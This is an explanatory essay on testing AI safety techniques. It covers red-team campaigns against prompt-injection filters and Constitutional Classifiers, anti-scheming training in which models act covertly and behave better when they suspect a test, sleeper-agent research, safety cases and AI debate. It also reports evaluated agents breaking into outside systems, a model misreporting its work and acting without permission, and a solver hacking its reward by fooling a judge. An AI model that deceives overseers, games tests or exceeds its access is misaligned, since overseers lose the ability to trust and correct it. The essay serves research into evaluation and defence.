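*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an AI system tried to extract three secrets given to a language model. The defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a filter in ordinary software, which blocked any answer containing text from the model's hidden instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result looks very strong. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

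The rule of three shows how much a clean record could prove. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the probability of no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 15,000 attacks, the bound is 3/15,000, or 0.02%. If the true success rate were higher, the chance of 15,000 straight failures would be less than 5%.

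The attacks in this experiment were not independent, however. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next. If it spent many rounds on a poor approach, the resulting prompts would tend to fail together. Kaur argues that testers should count such a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and repeat it from the beginning to get another.

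Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone and in combination with other defences, with three campaigns of 5,000 attacks for each. That makes 30,000 attacks in total, so their figure of 15,000 probably refers to each arrangement. The bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

| What counts as one trial | Trials with no leak | 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak per trial |
|---|---|---|
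| One prompt, if all are independent | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| One campaign against one arrangement | 3 | 63% |
| One campaign, with both arrangements together | 6 | 39% |

The first bound applies to a single prompt, and the other two apply to a new campaign of 500 rounds. Someone deciding whether to deploy the filter against persistent attackers needs to know the risk from a whole campaign, and three or six campaigns are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

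The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source. In the same experiment, a defence that repeats its security rules at both ends of the prompt went 276 rounds without a serious leak, then had one in round 277. After those 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, the rule of three would have put the success rate below about 0.11%. One success in roughly 2,770 attacks fits that bound. But an attacker who has found a working prompt can reuse it, and the bound doesn't apply to those repeated attacks.

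The scoring was another weakness. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching each answer for the exact secrets and for long phrases from the hidden instructions, which was much the same text the filter looked for. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter could have missed it and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The best argument for the filter, that nobody can persuade a fixed text comparison to ignore a match, applies only to exact matches.

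Clean results can still be useful evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 prompts to reach the same threshold, and at 0.01% they need about 30,000. Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, so they need more than these figures suggest.

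A few good campaigns can be more informative than thousands of prompts. Suppose a method is equally likely to be weak or sound (good enough to use), and a campaign would break 90% of weak methods but only 10% of sound ones. If the campaign fails to break the method, the chance that the method is weak falls from 50% to 10%. If the campaign would instead break 85% of sound methods, the chance falls only to 40%. Testers therefore need to know how often their attack breaks sound methods as well as weak ones.

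### Whether every first paper needs an adaptive attack

Requiring an adaptive attack in every first paper could discourage people from publishing partial ideas. Tramèr and colleagues argue that these attacks can't be automated and that each defence needs its own. A small team may not have the skill or time to design one. It may also expect reviewers to reject a method that the attack partly defeats, even one as promising as the randomised detector of 2017.

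*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an earlier period when researchers saw value in publishing a defence that worked in a narrow setting and letting others test it. It credits the stricter standard that followed with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention, but it gives no figures for this and does not estimate how many useful ideas researchers withheld or abandoned. The history of broken defences cannot provide that estimate either, because it covers only published methods.

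A team can publish early if it claims less. The paper on cascade adversarial training tested the method with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy when the attack could alter inputs by only half the usual limit. ICLR accepted it in the same year as defences with claimed accuracy of up to 80%, and only two of the nine defences, including this one, had claims that survived.

Describing a method modestly is not enough if the paper still makes a strong claim about it. Another team at the same conference told Athalye and colleagues that it had not intended its detection method as a defence. But its paper argued that attackers could not easily evade the method, and even an attack not designed to evade the detector reduced accuracy to 5%.

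The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the team wants other people to believe:

| What the team claims | What it should do before publication |
|---|---|
| The idea is interesting and stops some known attacks | Compare it with baselines, name the attacks, and state that nobody has tried an adaptive one |
| The method is robust within a stated limit | Run an adaptive attack, and show that the attack can find a planted weakness |
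| The method is ready for others to rely on | Do the same, repeat the campaign from the beginning, and invite outside attackers |

This arrangement works only if reviewers accept papers that make the first kind of claim. Reviewers accepted one such paper in 2018, which shows that this is possible but not that it is usual. If conferences reward only high robustness figures, authors will have a reason to claim more than their tests support, and editors and reviewers will have to fix this.

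Teams that do claim robustness have strong reason to attack their method before publishing. The 2020 attacks used familiar tools, and fixing one of the evaluations that failed the binarization test took little more than correcting a setting and running more steps. If teams don't do this, other researchers may build on a defence that doesn't work. Adding k-Winners Take All to adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone.

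A team that cannot design a good attack on its own method can still make one easier for others by releasing its code and a complete specification. When Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017, they first had to rebuild seven of them because the developers did not release their code even when asked.

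## Independent tests before and after deployment

Before a company relies on a safety technique, people who did not build it should try to break it. The company has to decide who will test it, which version they will attack, how much they will see, and what result would stop the deployment. It should decide what result would stop the deployment before the test starts, because a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

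### Testers, versions and stopping rules

OpenAI has hired outside red teams for major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that internal testers go first, to find out where outsiders should look. Internal testers can also do the work when legal problems or trade secrets rule out outside access. Outsiders bring expertise the company lacks and have fewer conflicts of interest.

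The white paper also compares the versions that a company could give them:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards, before release | What the model could do if every safeguard failed | Harder to use, and unlike the product |
| Model with some safeguards, before release | Whether its trained refusals hold, while developers can still design the rest | Still unlike the product |
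| Complete system, before release | Whether filters and other outer layers hold | May lack the staff and software that respond to misuse |
| Deployed system | How everything works together | Users already have access |

Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings about an early version of a model may be obsolete by the time the company has added its safeguards. Testing the bare model early still helps in judging a technique such as a filter, because it shows whether the model could have given the answers that the filter blocks. But the decision to deploy should depend on the results of attacking the complete system.

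Stopping rules are often vague. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

A comparison with the previous model is easier to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This kind of rule catches a decline, but it will pass a model that is as bad as the previous one.

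### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to public test

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then use a language model to generate examples of each and train two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the model's answer as it is being written and can cut it off.

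*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs help with most of them. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same trick works at nearly every step.

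The team tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 actively took part. The team told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if an automated marking scheme gave it at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer.

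Over two months, the participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Of their 113 reports, nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than the classifiers. One report seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let text through briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

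The result was good, but the prototype was too cautious to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. To fix this, the team described more kinds of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the revised version's refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. The revised version added 23.7% to computing costs.

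The bounty hunters never attacked the revised version. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. That is a large improvement, but the developers measured it on a set of attacks they had assembled themselves, which could not adapt to the defence.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which people tried to jailbreak a model protected by classifiers. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. If Anthropic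 had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels.

| Stage | Human testing | Result | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% of traffic refused; high computing cost |
| Revised version | None from the bounty | 4.4% of automated jailbreaks succeeded | 0.38 points more refusals; 23.7% more computing |
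| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak | Not reported separately |
| Final 2026 system | About 1,736 hours | One serious failure, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of traffic refused; 3.5% of the earlier classifiers' computing cost |

Anthropic had loosened the classifiers before the demonstration, but this may not be why they broke, because the two human tests also differed in other ways. The demonstration had fewer questions on a narrower subject. It also had an automatic grader that told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas bounty participants mostly got feedback once and could then resubmit. Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out, and that in real use the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers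 and update the filters. Both points are fair, and they mean that the demonstration measured the classifiers alone, under conditions that favoured the attacker.

### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed weaknesses in the original design, which judged answers without using the prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together. The new system needed more compute, so they added a small model to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening, using internal activity the guarded model already produces.

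Outside testers attacked each design. A failure counted as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
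| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and easy to verify. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to measure how often it would refuse before its refusals could affect users. They compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured the earlier design at 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the new architecture.

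The ranking by safety is less certain. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be about 48%. Together, the three newer systems had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, which is fair evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. There is little evidence that the final system is safer than the other two. These comparisons are also limited because they treat attempts as independent and because the questions and rewards changed between campaigns.

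According to a footnote, the bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Because the participants had missed failures in that system, there is another reason for caution about their finding no universal jailbreak in the final one. A company that wants to rely on the final system should have the same experts test it, and should publish the results.

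### Training against covert behaviour

When a filter fails, testers can examine the harmful answer it let through. Tests are harder to interpret when a technique is supposed to change what a model does in secret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a joint study of one such technique, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consult written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, before acting.

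The researchers then used 26 evaluations unlike the situations in the training. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. (Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*, a secondary summary, gives the same rates after training but a starting range of 8.7% to 19%.)

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

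Some arithmetic shows how large that part could be. Let u be the share of tests that the trained o3 did not recognise, and r its rate of covert action in those tests. The overall rate of 0.4% must be at least u × r, so

r ≤ 0.4% / u.

If o3 failed to recognise half of the tests, its covert rate in them was at most 0.8%, still far below 13%. If it failed to recognise a tenth, the rate in those was at most 4%. Awareness could explain the entire improvement only if o3 recognised at least about 97% of the tests. But researchers can count only the cases in which a model mentions its suspicion, so they may miss others.

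The problem has since become more common. In the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. They call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

Records of real use can supply some of the missing evidence. In November 2026 Apollo began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's staff will check whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether tests can bring out such behaviour. They will also check whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Records of internal use can help because a model that can recognise an artificial test may find it harder to tell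 which of thousands of ordinary tasks somebody will review.

### What scheduled public rounds achieve

Cryptographers have more experience with public attacks on unfinished methods. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. It accepted 69 proposals in 2017, kept 26 in January 2019, and narrowed these to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four methods and sent four others to another round of study.

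SIKE was one of the four that went on to further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, and specialists had studied it throughout the competition. The attack relied on a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in work unrelated to breaking codes.

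Fixed rounds give attackers a stable target while still letting builders improve their methods. NIST let teams revise their proposals between rounds, so each attack applied to a known version, and everyone knew when the next decision was due. Attackers could also build a reputation by breaking a candidate. In February 2022, Ward Beullens broke one of the seven finalists, the signature method Rainbow, with an attack that he said took a weekend on a laptop.

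The schedule also delayed reliance on the new algorithms. NIST had not made SIKE a standard, and when Google and Cloudflare tried it in 2019, they combined it with conventional encryption, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST published its first final standards in August 2024, almost eight years after it asked for proposals.

But surviving the rounds did not prove that SIKE was secure. By the rule of three, eleven years without a break rules out only average rates above about one break every four years, and even that assumes attackers worked equally hard throughout. Breaking SIKE took an idea from another part of mathematics, which more years of the usual attacks might never have produced. An AI company that runs rounds should therefore invite people from other fields and keep a second safeguard behind any technique that survives.

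AI companies can't spend eight years on each filter, but they could freeze a version for a month, invite attacks, revise it and repeat. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers were fairly close to this. The main difference from NIST's process is that Anthropic built the method, chose the testers and judged the results, whereas NIST judged other people's work.

### Permanent internal critics

Outside testers usually work on a model from shortly before its release until soon afterwards. Some companies also employ critics year-round. In January 2024 Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to attack the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations. The team tries to show that the tests used to decide whether Anthropic may release a model, and the promises attached to those tests, would not be enough. Its members do not run those tests themselves.

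The team grew out of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study that trained models to behave badly when a certain signal appeared and found that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Anthropic's developers can use such models to improve their techniques, but if they use the same ones for too long, they may end up with a technique that works only on those models. The team said it would therefore want to keep other, more natural examples of deception in reserve.

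Permanent critics can examine a technique while it is still easy to change, and they see failures that never appear in a paper. But they share an employer with the people they criticise, so the Defense Science Board's warning about red teams losing their independence applies to them. A company can reduce this risk by letting its critics publish unwelcome results and report to somebody who does not run the project. Hubinger's team acknowledged at the start that a serious effort that found nothing dangerous would provide some reassurance but no guarantee.

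### Safety cases before training

Tests before release come too late to prevent harm that a model does during training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a written argument for safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

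Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to connect each test to a claim. For example, the claim that a sandbox will contain a new model might rest on a month of attacks by another model of similar ability. A reader can then ask what happens if the new model turns out to be more capable.

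OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The proposal covers training methods, containment and monitoring. An account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
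3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a new problem that may invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run affected.

The dissent report guarantees a critic a hearing at a fixed point, and individual vetoes mean that a majority cannot outvote a worried safety head. But everyone with a veto works for the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They do address the problem that limited the anti-scheming study. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this recognition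 blocks further progress.

By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

OpenAI has also let outside assessors from Apollo and three other organisations see some training data, source code and unreleased models. thezvi points out that this is less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can at least see where evidence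 is missing.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a similar rule for the whole industry. Under their proposal, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. They left open who would enforce the limits, and their preferred measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between laboratories.

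### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a technique, on one model, in one setting, against the attackers at the time of the test. A company should repeat the test when any of these changes enough to matter.

Changes to the technique are the most obvious reason to test again, but they are also the easiest to overlook because each may look like routine maintenance. Anthropic revised its prototype to reduce needless refusals, but a new threshold or a smaller classifier can also let more attacks through. Changes to the model can matter just as much. The final 2026 classifier system uses a probe trained on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so using the system with any other model requires a new probe and a new test. A filter that reads only text depends less on the model it protects.

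In tests of containment, the model being contained is also the attacker. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold a stronger one, so it needs another test after every large gain in capability. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems and reach the internet.

Developers should run tests immediately after an incident or a new finding about a model's capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check its safeguards.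 Developers should also respond when an attack succeeds against another company's similar filter, even if nobody has yet tried it on theirs.

New tools and permissions are another reason to retest, since a filter tested in a chatbot may never have been tested on a model that can run code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that European rules require OpenAI to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI must also consider an update at least every six months.

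A fixed interval is useful because attackers improve even when the company changes nothing. Suppose a test costs t, new ways to break a safeguard appear λ times a year on average, and each costs h a year until somebody finds it. With tests every T years, a break goes unnoticed for about T/2 years, so the yearly cost is

t/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2t/λh). If a test costs 1 unit, a break appears every two years and an unnoticed break costs 16 units a year, the best interval is six months. If the harm is four times as large, it is three months. The formula assumes that each test finds every break, so a company with weaker tests will need to run them more often or improve them.

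## After a failed test: repair, shelve or abandon

The right response to a failed test depends on whether the fault lies in the technique's central idea, in an assumption behind it, or only in its implementation.

Two further questions about a proposed repair are whether it does anything besides block the failure that prompted it, and whether it lets the builders predict success on a test nobody has run yet. Suppose attackers get past a filter by writing in Welsh. If the builders add those Welsh prompts to a blocklist, they can expect to stop only those prompts. If they instead translate every prompt into English before filtering it, they can predict that attacks in Basque will fail too, and then check. Lakatos distinguished progressive from degenerating research programmes in much the same way.

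AI safety via debate shows how hard these questions can be. Researchers have spent eight years proposing, breaking and repairing it, mostly in public.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which would make honesty the best strategy.

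Their theoretical argument replaces the person with a simple computer program, H, that checks statements about a question q. If one debater, Alice, makes a statement x and the other, Bob, replies with y, Alice wins when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the same simple judge settle harder questions. If the debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check.

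For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below a billion. If she is lying, she must also be lying about the lower or the upper half of the range. Bob points to the false half, Alice divides it again, and after about thirty rounds the judge has only one number left to check. Bob can do this only if he knows which half contains the lie in every round. He always knows under the theorem's assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

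The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and said only experiments could show whether debate works with human judges.

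### Debates between people

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, and Christiano ran such experiments with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that the original game had many faults:

| Problem | What was at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judges were careless or reasoned poorly | The experiment | A screening test |
| Liars avoided precise answers | The rules | Structured rounds, each about a specific claim |
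| Liars changed what an ambiguous statement meant | The rules | Cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater |
| Liars asked the same question for ever | The rules | A small charge for choosing what to debate next |
| Honest debaters could not locate the error in a long argument | The assumption that they could | None |

The penalty for choosing the next topic does little besides stop endless repetition. Cross-examination was a better repair. The team introduced it to deal with ambiguity, but it also extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a complexity class thought to be larger.

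Barnes and Christiano had no repair for the last problem, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side knows how to find. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so her opponent, Bob, knows that one interval must contain a factor. But nobody knows a fast way to find it, so he cannot say which claim is false.

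The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. One honest physics argument had reached about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is about 55%.

Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory several years earlier. The human debates added evidence that a liar can create this problem in ordinary language, and the team could do so for every physics question it was studying. The evidence is a set of worked examples, with no success rate. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

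Besides affecting the rules of the game, this failure contradicted the claim that, in long arguments, refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It did not affect arguments short enough to check in full, or arguments that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano made this distinction themselves, and later theorists built on it.

### Repairs to the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a much more powerful dishonest opponent. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so the method covers fewer problems.

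In 2025 came a protocol for longer arguments, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe. It works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
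4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns points for errors in Bob's probabilities, but only if she named the right direction.

Bob no longer has to find the mistake. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither of them knows which it is, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and then she earns little because Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

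The protocol's guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. An argument whose conclusion fails if any one of a thousand steps is wrong has a far higher ρ.

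Under these assumptions, an honest prover can secure a minimum reward. If Bob has enough extra computing power, a dishonest prover will earn less on average, whether or not her argument is stable. The extra power he needs grows with 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the protocol suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

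The protocol therefore rejects false arguments but also some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell whether an unstable argument is true. They claim to avoid obfuscation in the title but only to mitigate it in the abstract, which is more accurate.

The proof also needed repair. An early version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

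The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when most do not. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random one of the papers she counts as support, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her.

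In general his chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρ^d over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 repeated debates would give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is a lot of debates, but checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments if every claim rested on 99 papers. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the opponent does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average, and only if Bob adapted to Alice's strategy.

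Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it only asks people for judgments and uses the answers. This is an unusually clear reason to stop trying repairs of this kind. Debate can handle more fragile arguments only if we assume something more about human judgment.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Meanwhile, other researchers tested simpler forms of debate. They needed judges who knew less than the debaters, so many hid information from the judge. For instance, the debaters could read a story, while the judge had to answer questions about it without seeing it. The researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

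*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies (Michael et al., 2023; Khan et al., 2024; Kenton et al., 2024). Human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When people acted as consultants, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. An earlier experiment with short debates and limited access to the text (Parrish et al., 2022) had found no benefit from debate.

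*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that most positive results depend on this artificial barrier. The criticism is sound, although Irving and colleagues proposed the same substitution in 2018, replacing a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". A judge who cannot see a story mainly needs someone to find the right passage, which is much easier than finding an unknown error in a long argument. These experiments therefore barely address the 2020 objection.

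Later studies removed the barrier, with mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used problems in code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Weak models may be unable to follow the exchange well enough to benefit from it, which would explain both results.

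The original proposal was about training, which took longer to test. A 2023 attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

Google DeepMind then tested whether debate improves the answers themselves. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a third judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose higher and levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best result with the judge alone and the best result from training on the correct answers.

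To get this result, the team had to limit the length of the critic's visible output. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's output misled the judge and accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, the critiques contained capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a short critique may leave out something important. The limit was meant to fix one failure, and nobody yet knows whether it will work on longer tasks, where a real flaw may take more space to explain.

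Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried training with the prover-estimator protocol itself and reported that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure. But they used a model with about one billion parameters and at most 100 rounds of training. In their runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A model that cannot follow the protocol is a poor test of it, so this failure should count mainly against the implementation until someone repeats the experiment with larger models.

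By October 2026, debate had better theory than in 2018 and some encouraging training results, but no large experiment had combined the two. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would need to show before relying on debate: that the system has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The mathematics experiment gives evidence about the link between debating and correct answers for one kind of problem, but it does not show that a system would be honest about its own research.

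### Whether the objection delayed debate

The 2020 objection clearly improved the theory. The 2025 protocol was a direct response to it, and the stability condition makes precise what Barnes and Christiano had said about arguments that survive a few errors. Without the objection, researchers might have spent years training models on a game that a liar could win.

The failed test may also have delayed work on debate. Barnes and Christiano moved towards other approaches, such as ways to trust what a model has learned from data, and suggested that further progress would come from theory or machine-learning experiments instead of human debates. But others carried on, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an agenda under way at Anthropic and New York University. Experiments were probably also slow because language models in 2018 were too poor at conversation to debate,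 which is why Irving and colleagues used images of digits.

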